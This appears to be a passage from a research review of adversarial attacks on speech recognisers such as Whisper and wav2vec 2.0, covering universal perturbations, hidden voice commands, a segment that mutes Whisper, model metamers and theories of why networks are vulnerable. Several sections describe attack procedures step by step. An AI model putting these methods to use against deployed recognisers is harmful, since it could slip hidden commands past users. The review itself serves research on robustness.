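The direct test is to give a recogniser random and optimised changes of the same size. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) did this in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, before their main work on audio compression. They used 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and scaled each to a peak of 1. The random changes were uniform noise between −ε and ε. The optimised changes had the same bound and came from 100 gradient steps that raised the loss on the correct transcript. They tested two recognisers, the base version of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, a CTC model that works from the raw waveform.

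| Bound ε | Whisper, noise | Whisper, optimised | wav2vec 2.0, noise | wav2vec 2.0, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 5.25% | 5.25% | 3.94% | 3.94% |
| 0.0001 | 5.28% | 6.75% | 3.89% | 5.77% |
| 0.001 | 5.21% | 38.46% | 3.89% | 10.06% |
| 0.005 | 5.51% | 76.78% | 4.02% | 17.38% |
| 0.01 | 5.60% | 82.09% | 4.43% | 23.23% |
| 0.02 | 6.14% | 95.52% | 5.23% | 34.12% |

At ε = 0.005, no sample changes by more than one two-hundredth of the recording's peak. Noise of that size added about a quarter of a percentage point to Whisper's word error rate, while the optimised change added more than 71 points. The two had similar scores on PESQ, a measure of audio quality, with 2.97 for the noise and 2.85 for the optimised change, compared with 4.64 for the unaltered recordings. On STOI, an automatic measure of intelligibility with a maximum of 1, the noise scored 0.993 and the optimised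 change 0.982.

The optimised change scored slightly worse on both measures, and it may also contain more energy, up to three times as much if most samples sit at the limit. But other rows of the table show that size does not account for the errors. Noise at ε = 0.02 has more than five times the energy of any perturbation bounded by 0.005, and its PESQ score is only 1.63, yet Whisper's WER with it was 6.14%. Even the optimised change at ε = 0.001, with a PESQ score of 4.12, caused far more errors than this noise.

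The direction of the change mattered for both recognisers, but to very different degrees. wav2vec 2.0 made far fewer errors than Whisper at every bound from 0.001 up. The experiment used one small version of each model and recordings of people reading aloud, so it does not show which design makes fewer errors in general.

Xie and colleagues matched white noise and adversarial changes by energy instead of by the largest sample change, so the sceptic's objection does not apply. They altered three seconds of each recording at an SNR of 20 dB. White noise changed the WER of a larger wav2vec 2.0 model by no more than 0.2 percentage points from its usual 2%. A gradient search on each recording raised the WER to between 11.6% and 17.0%, depending on where the altered stretch began. In its best setting, their trained generator raised it to the 35.6% already mentioned, so the gradient search, with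 only 40 steps, had not found the worst possible change.

### A result that seems to disagree

*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, reporting that the speech recogniser Whisper responds mainly to the magnitude of a distortion and is less sensitive to structured manipulation.

They mainly studied a different kind of model, one that answers questions about videos from the picture and the sound. They searched for ten-second sounds that would make one such model, VideoLLaMA2, give wrong answers when added to a video's soundtrack. They made seven of these sounds, each with a different objective, then added them to LibriSpeech recordings and ran Whisper large-v2 on the results. The two most damaging sounds raised Whisper's WER by about 96 and 97 percentage points, while the four mildest raised it by 10 points or less.

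The gradients in these searches came from VideoLLaMA2, whose audio encoder is not Whisper's. The sounds were therefore not optimised for Whisper, and the experiment could not show how Whisper responds to a change aligned with its own gradient. The sounds were also very loud. The search could change each sample by between 0.3 and 1.0 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.005 in the central row of Prescott and colleagues' test. A variant of SNR that ignores overall volume ranged from +0.56 dB, where the added sound has nearly as much energy as the speech, down to −11.48 dB, where it has 14 times as much. At such levels, the added sound can cause many errors simply by masking the speech.

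Even so, magnitude explains the results poorly. The sound designed to disturb VideoLLaMA2's audio encoder had an SNR of −1.77 dB and raised Whisper's WER by 96 points. Another, designed to draw the model's attention away from the picture, had almost the same SNR, −1.02 dB, but raised WER by 10 points. A third, which combined all the objectives, was considerably louder at −6.23 dB but raised WER by only 49 points. Hussain and colleagues base their conclusion partly on LPIPS, an image-similarity measure that they apply to spectrograms, but the first two sounds also have similar LPIPS scores, 0.08 and 0.07. Elsewhere they attribute the first sound's effect to "structured vulnerabilities", which is hard to reconcile with their main claim.

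The work does not describe a random-noise control for Whisper. Every search started from a recording of ringing bells, so adding the original recording at the same levels would have been a good comparison. A perturbation optimised on Whisper itself would have been another.

In Xie and colleagues' transfer test, perturbations made for other recognisers at an SNR of 20 dB left Whisper-small within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual WER of 4%. This suggests that the findings are consistent with each other. A quiet perturbation is very damaging when it is made for Whisper but does little when it is made for another type of model, although a loud one made for another type of model can still do a great deal of damage.

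### One perturbation for many recordings

The searches described so far mostly fit a perturbation to one recording. A universal perturbation is a single sound that works on many recordings, including ones not used to find it.

In a linear recogniser, the gradient of w · x would be w for every recording, so a single perturbation aligned with w would work on all of them. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the recording, so a single perturbation that works on many recordings needs an explanation. It must also work wherever the words fall in time.

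*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) describes a single perturbation, about nine seconds long, built to disrupt DeepSpeech's transcripts of many different recordings. The procedure goes through 5,000 recordings and adds the current perturbation to each. If the transcript barely changes, a short gradient search finds a small addition that disrupts it. The procedure adds this to the perturbation and clips the result to the allowed size. The paper counts a success only when the number of inserted, deleted and substituted characters exceeds half the length of the original transcript.

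The perturbation, limited to 300 units on the 16-bit scale (about −32 dB on average), succeeded on 89% of recordings it had not been fitted to. Uniform noise with the same limit succeeded far less often. The perturbation was at about the same level as Carlini and Wagner's basic attack, but it was untargeted, meaning it did not have to produce a chosen transcript.

Neekhara and colleagues take their result as evidence that the boundaries between outputs are oriented similarly around different recordings. Some of this similarity extends to other networks. The same perturbation succeeded on 42% of recordings with a recogniser based on WaveNet, and a slightly louder one succeeded on 63%. The results for Whisper-small show that this transfer has limits.

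Xie and colleagues also fitted a single three-second perturbation to wav2vec 2.0 and repeated it over each recording. It raised WER to between 10.0% and 18.5%, about as much as the perturbations they found separately for each recording. Much of the increase therefore did not depend on what the speaker was saying.

Whisper's vocabulary includes a special token that marks the end of the transcript, and if the decoder produces this token first, the transcript is empty. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) searched for a 0.64-second sound that would cause this when added before a recording, leaving the speech itself unchanged. They maximised the probability of the end token over a set of LibriSpeech recordings while limiting the sound's amplitude to 0.02.

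Adversarial audio segments, one fitted to each of eight Whisper models, produced empty transcripts for 97.8% to 99.7% of new recordings. Without them, Whisper would have output about 18 words per recording. A random segment had no effect. The fitted segments also worked on more than 90% of recordings from talks, television broadcasts and another collection of read speech. The failures were mostly on long recordings, and even those transcripts lost many words.

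Raina and colleagues also used the size of the gradient to measure how strongly the first output token depended on each part of the input. When the attack succeeded on a medium-sized Whisper model, the gradient was 3,371 for the short segment and 143 for all the speech after it. When the attack failed, the gradient was 314 for the segment and 803 for the speech.

The segment's energy is spread fairly evenly across all frequencies, so Raina and colleagues infer that it would sound like static. They call it an acoustic realisation of the end token, but no speaker pronounces that token, so the segment has no natural sound to resemble. A search can fit one segment to several Whisper models, but a segment made for one model is unlikely to silence another. The effect also depends on the task. With the medium-sized multilingual model, the segment that muted 97.8% of English transcriptions muted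 only 10.5% of recordings when the task was to translate French into English.

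## Which different sounds does a recogniser treat as the same word?

The perturbations described so far change a recogniser's output while a listener still hears the same words. A recogniser can also give the same output for sounds that a listener hears as different, which is called excess invariance. For example, it may output "left" both for a recording of the word and for a sound that any listener would call noise.

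A recogniser has to output "left" whether a child or an adult says it, fast or slowly, so it must ignore much of what differs between the recordings. It goes wrong when it also ignores differences that decide whether a person hears the word at all. Recognisers discard information first when they compute features by a fixed procedure, and again in their learned layers.

### Counting what the features discard

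Each time the window moves forward 10 milliseconds, it takes in 160 new samples, which the program reduces to 13 MFCCs or to 80 or 128 mel values. The count of 13 excludes the MFCCs' rates of change, because the program computes those from the MFCCs themselves.

A small change δ to the samples changes the features by about J · δ, where J is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per sample. The features stay almost unchanged when J · δ = 0. With 13 features and 160 samples, this gives 13 equations in 160 unknowns, so the samples can move in at least 160 − 13 = 147 independent directions.

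| Features per 10 ms step | New samples | Free directions per step, at least | Free directions per second, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 MFCCs | 160 | 147 | 14,700 |
| 80 mel values | 160 | 80 | 8,000 |
| 128 mel values | 160 | 32 | 3,200 |

These directions hold only for small changes, and they change as the sound does, but a search can follow them step by step and end up far from the sound it started with.

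Two sounds can differ in phase and fine spectral detail and still give a recogniser the same input. Phase is the point in its cycle at which each tone starts. The Fourier transform gives two numbers, a and b, for every frequency, but the power spectrum keeps only a² + b², so the pairs (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−4, 3) all give 25. Fine detail is lost when frequencies are grouped into bands. A window of 400 samples measures frequencies 40 Hz apart, while by the mel formula the highest of 80 bands are about 270 Hz apart. Each of those high bands therefore covers nearly seven measured frequencies, and energy can move among them without changing any band's total. Below about 600 Hz the bands are closer together than the measured frequencies, which leaves little room for such changes. MFCCs discard much more, so a voiced buzz and a whisper of the same vowel can have similar values.

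The count measures how much can change but not how different the result sounds. The mel scale imitates human hearing, which also discards information, so people probably would not notice changes in some of the free directions either. Experiments are needed to show whether changes in the other directions are enough to turn speech into noise.

### Fitting a waveform to chosen features

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes the harsh clips that a recogniser transcribed as phone commands. The researchers made their most successful clips for CMU Sphinx, an older kind of open-source recogniser, and they knew all of its constants. Sphinx computes 13 MFCCs for each frame of 410 samples, appends their rates of change, and compares the 39 values with stored descriptions of phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. It represents each phoneme as a short sequence of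 states. Eight bell curves describe the likely values in each state, and the most likely path through the states gives the words.

Their first attempt with this knowledge relied on the features alone. They took the MFCCs y of a command and used gradient steps to find samples x that minimised

‖MFCC(x) − y‖²

so that the new sound shared nothing with the original except these values. It was no improvement on a cruder method, which converted a command to MFCCs and back without any knowledge of the recogniser and left many of the results understandable. This is a useful negative result. A search had at least 147 free directions in every step and still did not hide the speech, presumably because the 13 values themselves carry much of what people need to understand a word.

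In the version that worked, Carlini and colleagues started from the command's text instead of a recording. They converted the phrase into phonemes and the phonemes into states. For each state they took the centre of one of its eight curves, a set of 39 values that Sphinx scores as highly likely, and calculated which 13 MFCCs would come closest to producing it given the previous frames. They then fitted a waveform one frame at a time. The previous frame had already fixed the first 250 samples of each new one, so they adjusted the remaining 160 by gradient descent until the frame's MFCCs approached the chosen values.

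They also shortened the phonemes to about four frames each, where ordinary speech might take a dozen. Unlike people, Sphinx is fairly insensitive to how long a state lasts. It recognised one finished command 82 of the 100 times a loudspeaker played it, while only one of 377 transcriptions by paid listeners matched the meaning of the phrase.

The speech disappeared only once the search could also choose among the many feature sequences that Sphinx accepts for the same phrase. The experiment introduced these sequences and the short phonemes together, so we can't tell which confused listeners more. The procedure doesn't apply to modern networks, which have no list of bell-curve centres to look up, but the argument about discarded samples applies to any recogniser that uses the same kind of features.

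Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, went back to the features and left the learned part of the recogniser alone. They distorted recorded commands in four ways:

- reversing short stretches of the waveform in time
- replacing the phases with random ones
- adding loud tones above the range that recognisers keep
- speeding the recording up

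A recogniser can treat a stretch of sound played backwards as the same word because reversing it doesn't change its power spectrum. Adding high tones also works because a filter removes them before the recogniser computes its features, although people still hear them.

Abdullah and colleagues tested distorted recordings on twelve systems, ten for transcription and two for identifying speakers. Every system gave the right output for some of the recordings. Seven of the systems were commercial services whose workings the researchers did not know. They argue from research on hearing that people would not understand the sounds, but they ran no listening test.

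Their explanation, that different sounds produce virtually the same features, is only partly right. The reversed stretches were much shorter than a recogniser's window and did not line up with it, so the features were similar but not equal, and the recogniser also had to tolerate the difference. This fits their observation that a model, which they believe was trained on too little noisy speech, failed on the most distorted recordings when a loudspeaker played them but handled milder ones. The failure of Mozilla's DeepSpeech is not evidence that the method works without fixed features. They count it as a system without predefined signal processing, but Carlini and Wagner had to pass their gradient through its MFCC computation.

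### Model metamers

To find out what the learned layers ignore, a researcher can synthesise a sound that produces nearly the same activations as a natural sound in one stage of a model, but is otherwise free to differ. Such a sound is called a model metamer. The idea comes from the study of colour vision, where metamers are lights that have different mixtures of wavelengths but look identical because they produce the same response in the eye.

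In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made model metamers for two networks that recognise words, CochResNet50 and CochCNN9. Both networks convert sound into a cochleagram, a kind of spectrogram whose filters imitate the inner ear, and then pass it through a convolutional network. The metamers were made from 400 two-second clips of speech.

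1. Play the clip x to the network and store the activations A at one stage.
2. Begin a new waveform x′ as very quiet white noise.
3. Change x′ by gradient steps, with the weights fixed, to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A′ holds the activations that x′ produces at that stage. There were 24,000 steps for each sound.
4. Check the match. By three measures, A and A′ had to be more alike than the activations of randomly paired training clips, of which the experimenters drew a million pairs. The network also had to give both sounds the same word.
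5. Play x′ to people and ask them which word they hear.

If g is the network's stages up to the chosen one and h is the remaining stages, then g(x′) = g(x) implies h(g(x′)) = h(g(x)). Later stages cannot recover a difference that an earlier stage has removed, so the set of metamers can only stay the same or grow from one stage to the next. A late-stage metamer need not match the original at earlier stages. In a 2019 experiment with the same method, the activations that late-stage metamers produced in an early layer were no closer to the original's than expected by chance.

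Activation maximisation can produce odd sounds just by driving a network to an extreme, as with Mishra and colleagues' singing detector. Metamers avoid this problem because their activations nearly match those of an ordinary recording, so if a metamer sounds like noise, extreme scores are not the reason. Feather and colleagues also used no speech prior, because a prior would make the sounds more natural and hide the difference the test is meant to find.

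Listeners typed the word they heard in the middle of each clip, out of 793 possible words, and matching words appeared as they typed. They were not asked whether the metamer sounded the same as the original, since a network that recognises only words may reasonably ignore whose voice it is. Twenty people took part in the test of the two normally trained networks, after checks on their headphones and their performance on other clips. On natural speech, online listeners did about as well as people in the laboratory, who got 86% right in an earlier version of the test.

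Listeners could recognise metamers from the early stages. For both networks, recognition fell steeply at the late stages, towards the chance level of 1 in 793 (0.13%), and the sounds resembled noise. The networks still classified these sounds as the original word. This is partly because the experimenters discarded any sound that the network labelled differently, but few sounds with matching activations failed that check.

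Results from the image networks that Feather and colleagues tested in parallel count against the obvious alternative explanation, a poor match between the activations. The correlations were generally close to 1, and the small differences in quality of match did not predict which metamers people recognised. Feather and colleagues also concede that gradient steps from noise may not sample a network's metamers evenly, which makes it risky to compare two networks by how badly they fail. Uneven sampling does not undermine the finding that each network's invariances differ from human ones, though, because a network with human invariances would have no unrecognisable metamers to find.

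Failing the test is more informative than passing it. A network that only copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for each sound is the sound itself, but it would recognise nothing.

### Aliasing, and what training adds

Recognisers treat some different sounds as the same because many network layers keep only every second or every fourth value. Keeping every second value of the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, starting with the first, gives 1, 1, 1. A constant sequence of ones gives the same result, so the difference between a rapid alternation and a steady level is lost to every later layer. Engineers call this aliasing, and the usual remedy is to smooth the values before discarding any. If each value becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the alternation averages out to 0 and the constant stays at 1.

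Smoothing also loses some information, because it makes a fast alternation look like silence. However, the alternation no longer looks like a different signal.

In 2019, Feather, Durango and colleagues applied this remedy to a five-layer word recogniser by replacing its shrinking steps with weighted averages (*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*). Sixteen listeners heard metamers from the old and new designs and chose one of 587 words for each. The new design's metamers were easier to recognise, but those from its deepest layers remained unrecognisable, so aliasing only partly explains why people can't recognise the metamers.

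The same experiment also tested the new design with random weights, before any training. Unlike the trained networks, it produced metamers that remained recognisable even when they were generated from deep layers. Its wiring was identical, so training had added invariances that listeners do not have. Training on everyday sounds instead of words, or on both at once, also changed the results. The experimenters had mixed the training speech with background sounds from a collection of hundreds of thousands of clips, so the recordings were hardly too clean.

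Feather and colleagues also made some metamers of DeepSpeech, but did not test them on listeners. All of them sounded unnatural, even those from the first layers. The researchers attributed this to the network's MFCC input, which discards audible information before any learned layer processes the sound. A cochleagram keeps more of that information, so metamers from the early layers of networks that use one sound more natural.

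### Invariances peculiar to one model

A recogniser might ignore these differences because it does not need them for its task. Any network that has to pick one word out of 793 can ignore whatever does not help to tell those words apart. If that were the full explanation, networks with the same task should ignore much the same things, and one network's metamers should also be metamers for another.

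Models mostly do not recognise the words in each other's metamers. In the 2023 experiments, Feather and colleagues tested each auditory model's metamers on all the others. There were about 17 models, most of them variants of the two designs with different training. When a metamer came from a deeper layer of a normally trained network, other models were worse at naming its word, although the network that produced it had no difficulty. Sound networks agreed with each other somewhat more than image networks did, perhaps because the sound networks all began with the same simulated ear.

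Feather and colleagues call the invariances responsible "idiosyncratic", meaning that they are specific to one network's design and weights and that neither the task nor the training recordings require them. Training determines how a network handles speech, but many different sets of weights handle speech equally well while responding differently to other sounds. These differences arise even between networks with the same design and training data, which is why most of Soomro and colleagues' fooling sounds failed on their second classifier.

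Listeners' success at naming the word in a metamer closely followed that of the other networks. A researcher can therefore screen out bad metamers with a set of other models before paying any listeners. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) takes this idea further for images by generating metamers from several networks together.

The distorted commands of Abdullah and colleagues worked on twelve different systems because they exploited the fixed features, which many recognisers compute in nearly the same way. Every model that uses these features loses the information they discard. The learned layers discard different information in different models, which is one reason a sound fitted to one recogniser so often fails on another.

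Each person might have private invariances too, in which case the metamers would reflect a general property of recognition systems and not a fault of networks. Nobody can test this by running gradient steps through a listener's brain, although *MAME*, a method for vision, does search for metamers using people's responses as feedback. Feather and colleagues counter that less aliasing and some changes to training made networks' private invariances much smaller. This shows that a recognition system can avoid them, but people may still have them.

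Perhaps brains keep the acoustic variation instead of discarding it. A system could store the word along one direction and the speaker along another, then use only the first to name the word. Its answer would be the same for every speaker, even though it had kept the information about the speaker. *Invariant correlation* reports that brain responses to phonemes are only partly invariant to acoustic detail, which is compatible with this idea. Earlier studies had suggested that some areas respond to the phoneme as a category.

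### Why curing one fault need not cure the other

Excess sensitivity, where a model's output changes but what a listener hears does not, is easy to confuse with excess invariance, because in both cases the model and the listener disagree. Two detectors for the word "yes" show the difference. Suppose a sound consists of just two numbers, u and v, and people hear "yes" whenever u is above 0 and v is between −1 and 1. Detector A accepts every sound with u above 0 and ignores v. Detector B accepts a sound only if u is above 0.9 and v is between −1 and 1.

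| Sound (u, v) | Listener | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | "yes" | accepts | accepts |
| (0.8, 0) | "yes" | accepts | rejects |
| (1, 50) | noise | accepts | rejects |

Detector B is too sensitive. A move from 1 to 0.8 makes it drop the word, though the change means nothing to a listener. But it never accepts a sound that people would not call "yes". Detector A accepts every "yes" that people hear, so no perturbation that leaves the word intact can make it miss the word, but it also accepts an endless strip of noise.

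Repairing B means making it accept more sounds, and repairing A means making it accept fewer. The usual way to make a model accept more is to require the same output for everything within some distance of a known example. The sound (5, 0) is also a "yes", at a distance of 4 from (1, 0). A detector that accepted everything within that distance of (1, 0) would accept (5, 0), but fixing the sensitivity this way would create an invariance, because the detector would also accept (−2, 0) and (1, 3), which nobody hears as "yes".

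*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that this problem arises with any distance measure that does not agree with human judgement. It also proves that finding a measure that does agree is as hard as the recognition task, because with such a measure one could label every new input correctly by giving it the label of its nearest known example.

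Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on handwritten digits. For 87% of the test images, one classifier was mathematically guaranteed to give the original image's correct digit as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered images within that limit so that people saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automatic procedure and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee still held, but it applied to the original label, which was no longer correct.

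Their definition of an invariance error is too narrow for hidden commands and metamers. It counts only altered inputs that people assign to another class and excludes those they regard as rubbish, which would include most of the sounds in this section. The geometry is the same in both cases, but the sounds that a speech recogniser wrongly accepts seem to be mostly noise rather than other words.

The faults can vary separately. Two of the image networks that Feather and colleagues tested in 2023 were about equally resistant to adversarial perturbations, but people recognised one network's metamers much more often, mainly those from its middle stages. That network smoothed its data before shrinking it, while the other began with a block modelled on the visual cortex. In sound networks, adversarial training, which is meant to reduce excess sensitivity, also makes metamers more recognisable,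 though less so than natural speech.

### Larger speech models

The auditory networks in these experiments choose one word from a fixed list. No metamer study of a large transcription model such as Whisper seems to have appeared by late 2026, though *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to networks that process graphs. Whisper would be a good candidate, because its log mel spectrogram leaves at least 3,200 to 8,000 free directions per second before the first learned layer, and Park's search easily found noise that Whisper transcribed as a sentence about an apple. But Park matched only the output, not the activations of a real recording, so we cannot tell from this result at which stage Whisper stops distinguishing the noise from speech.

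Other recent comparisons of large models with human hearing are less direct. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) examines sound symbolism, the tendency of people to associate certain speech sounds with qualities such as roundness or sharpness. Of eight models that combine speech and language, the best produced ratings that correlated with people's at 0.47, compared with a maximum of 0.84 set by the consistency of the human ratings. Three showed no significant correlation. The models' ratings were also only weakly related to the acoustic cues that predicted people's ratings, so the models' representation of sound is a likely cause. This difference in how models and people interpret natural sounds may well accompany excess invariance, but a low correlation does not show that a model represents two different sounds as the same.

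*A Model of Continuous Speech Recognition Reproduces Signatures of Human Speech Perception* (Elbanna, 2025), by contrast, presents PARROT, a network with a simulated cochlea that turns continuous speech into linguistic units and shares some characteristic patterns of human perception. A network can have such similarities and still fail a metamer test. Feather and colleagues point out that networks that resemble people on natural or nearly natural sounds can behave quite differently on sounds derived from the network itself. Their own networks were among the best available predictors of activity in the auditory cortex, but how well a network predicted that activity was almost unrelated to how recognisable its metamers were.

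The question matters to anyone who uses a speech model in place of listeners. *Objective Intelligibility Prediction Using Distance Metrics on Speech Foundation Model Representations* (2026) tests whether distances between activations in Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, another model trained on unlabelled speech, predict how well people would understand a degraded recording. A small distance from the clean original is supposed to mean that the speech is still intelligible, but a metamer is built to have a distance of nearly zero, whatever it sounds like. These measures may work well on the kinds of degradation that researchers have checked against listeners. If the models have metamers like those of the smaller networks, though, a system trained to minimise such a distance could produce sounds that score almost perfectly and that nobody understands.

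## Why does training leave recognisers open to such changes?

More training data does not remove these weaknesses. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reports that Whisper is robust to noise and unfamiliar types of recording but vulnerable to both targeted and untargeted attacks. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is directions that training recordings never cover, faint patterns in those recordings, or the way a network stores what it has learned.

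### Directions that speech never covers

The training loss depends only on the network's output for real recordings. Researchers call the set of natural inputs a manifold, by analogy with a curved surface inside a larger space. According to the off-manifold account, adversarial inputs lie off this surface, where training barely constrains the output.

A linear score w · x shows how this could happen. Split the weights into w = w_s + w_f, where w_s covers the directions in which speech varies and w_f those in which it never does. For every recording w_f · x = 0, so the loss is the same whatever w_f is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

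∇_w L = L′(w · x) · x

which means that each training step adds a multiple of some recording to the weights. No sum of recordings has any component in the directions of w_f, so these weights keep the random values they had before training. Moving a sound a distance ε along w_f still changes its score by ε‖w_f‖.

A single perturbation along w_f should therefore work on many recordings but fail on a network trained from a different random start, because that network has a different w_f. The short segments that mute Whisper fit this description, since each worked on nearly every recording but rarely on another model.

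However, many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. In the linear model, this would reduce w_f to zero. Recordings also contain some background noise in almost every direction. If untested directions were the only cause, ordinary training should already remove much of the problem, although a deep network may not behave like the linear model.

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, tried to remove such directions from the input so that an attacker could not use them. They trained small recognisers of spoken digits on filtered sound, then altered 1,000 test recordings to make the recognisers output random strings of digits. One method removed frequencies above about 7,000 Hz, and another kept only the most slowly varying component of the signal. They measured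 WER against both the true text and the attacker's text. The last column shows WER against the attacker's text, so a high value there means that the attack failed.

| Processing before recognition | WER on unaltered speech | WER against the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79% | 10.5% |
| High frequencies removed | 0.80% | 44.3% |
| Slowest component, high frequencies removed | 2.21% | 94.1% |

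Removing the high frequencies barely reduced accuracy, so the recogniser did not need them for digits. But Pizarro and colleagues left adaptive attacks to later work. An attack limited to the remaining seven eighths of the frequency range might need a perturbation only √(8/7), or about 1.07, times as long as one that uses the full range, if the 2016 theorem on random directions roughly applies here. Processing that stopped the attack did not always restore the right words. In their example, they altered "five seven" to produce "eight six five", and after either kind of processing the output was "five five".

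A more basic difficulty is that models also make errors on natural inputs. Stutz and colleagues showed in 2019 that some adversarial images leave the set of natural images while others stay within it, and untested directions cannot explain those that stay within it. *There is more than one kind of robustness* reports that models trained to resist adversarial changes often generalise better to new kinds of recording, which would be surprising if adversarial changes used only directions that speech never takes.

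### Patterns that predict the word but that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that image classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They called these patterns non-robust features. People do not use them, so a person sees no change when an attacker reverses them.

Suppose a recording of "yes" raises each of 10,000 independent measurements by 0.03 on average, and a recording of "no" lowers each by 0.03. Each measurement also varies from clip to clip with a standard deviation of 1, so no single one is much use. But their sum averages +300 for "yes" and −300 for "no", with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 99.9% of the time. Lowering every measurement of a "yes" by 0.06, a small fraction of its normal variation, makes this classifier wrong 99.9% of the time.

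Training for accuracy favours this sum, and more recordings of the same kind only make the network's estimate of it more precise. The attack aligns its changes with the network's weights, as in the linear argument about small changes, but here the weights reflect a real pattern in the recordings. Two networks trained on similar recordings should both learn that pattern, so a perturbation that reverses it in one should also work on the other.

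Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation by altering images so that a classifier labelled them wrongly, then training a new classifier on the altered images with those wrong labels. To a person, the images were simply mislabelled, but the new classifier tended to label ordinary, unaltered images correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) includes this result among the facts that any theory of adversarial examples must explain.

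If the experimenters choose the wrong labels at random, each new label is related to the perturbation, not to the picture's visible content. The new classifier could not learn anything about real pictures from perturbations that exploited only accidents of the old classifier's weights. The result is therefore strong evidence that at least some perturbations contain patterns useful for the task.

In a speech version, experimenters would alter clips of "yes" until a classifier returned "no", label them "no", and do the same with the other words. They would then train a new classifier on the altered clips and test it on unaltered recordings. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) applies the predictive-pattern account to speech, but only as a hypothesis for why perturbations transfer between recognisers, which is less direct evidence than such an experiment would give.

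### More properties than dimensions

Networks often represent a property of the input as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. One direction might stand for an "s" sound and another for a question. Researchers also call these properties features, but they are not the features that a recogniser computes from the waveform. In superposition, a network represents more properties than the layer has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

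If property i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, each of length 1, the activations are h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. Reading off property j gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ aᵢ(v_j · vᵢ), with the sum running over every property i other than j.

The network's reading of a target property includes interference from other properties that overlap with it. This interference usually stays small because most properties are absent from any one input, and the network can set small readings to zero. Suppose that 100 properties each overlap with the target by 0.1, and that the network sets readings below 0.5 to zero. An ordinary sound with three of these properties at strength 1 adds only 0.3 to the reading. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which exceeds the threshold, even though this change has a smaller L2 norm (1) than the three ordinary properties (about 1.7).

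In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found this effect in tiny networks that pass a list of properties through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. As superposition formed, vulnerability to adversarial changes more than tripled. They hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial inputs in practice.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with networks that compress 100 properties into 20 dimensions. When they made properties rarer, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the number of properties stored and the vulnerability. They then fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that the activations of adversarially trained versions were easier to reconstruct. They took this as a sign of less superposition, but they could not change superposition in ResNet18 directly to test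 whether its vulnerability would also change.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They built networks that must choose one of k classes using only m dimensions, and defined the correct answer by a formula so they could check that an attack had not changed the correct answer. For a linear network, the best direction of attack can be calculated from the overlaps between the classes. Perturbations found by gradient search closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it kept the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

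Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers gave a less clear result. With two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps predicted quite well how an attack would disturb the classes it did not aim at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that resistance to attack stayed about equally low across these widths. Superposition in the last layer therefore cannot be the only cause of vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary.

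*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence against the simplest version of the account, in which adversarial training always reduces superposition. The researchers estimated the number of properties from how evenly activity spreads over the components of a sparse autoencoder. In small image classifiers, adversarial training sometimes doubled this number on tasks with two classes and cut it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wide networks tended to gain properties, while narrow ones tended to lose them. Both this number and Gorton and Lewis's reconstruction error are only proxies, so it is unclear how far the two results conflict.

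Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi used a toy network with 20 dimensions and 100 properties, 30 strong and 70 weak, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at every setting. But the attack could move an input by about a tenth of its average length, which by the stated settings is roughly five to seven times the largest value of a weak property. Such an attack was almost certain to make the weak properties useless, so the result illustrates the idea but is only a weak test of it.

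These experiments used toy data and images, not speech. Whisper chooses among more than 50,000 text tokens using internal vectors of at most 1,280 numbers, so its token directions must overlap. DeepSpeech chooses among only about 30 symbols per frame, and its internal vectors have far more than 30 numbers, so it could easily give each symbol a separate direction. Yet all of Carlini and Wagner's attacks on it succeeded. If superposition makes DeepSpeech vulnerable, the overlaps that matter must be in earlier layers, where they are much harder to measure.

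### Transfer between separately trained recognisers

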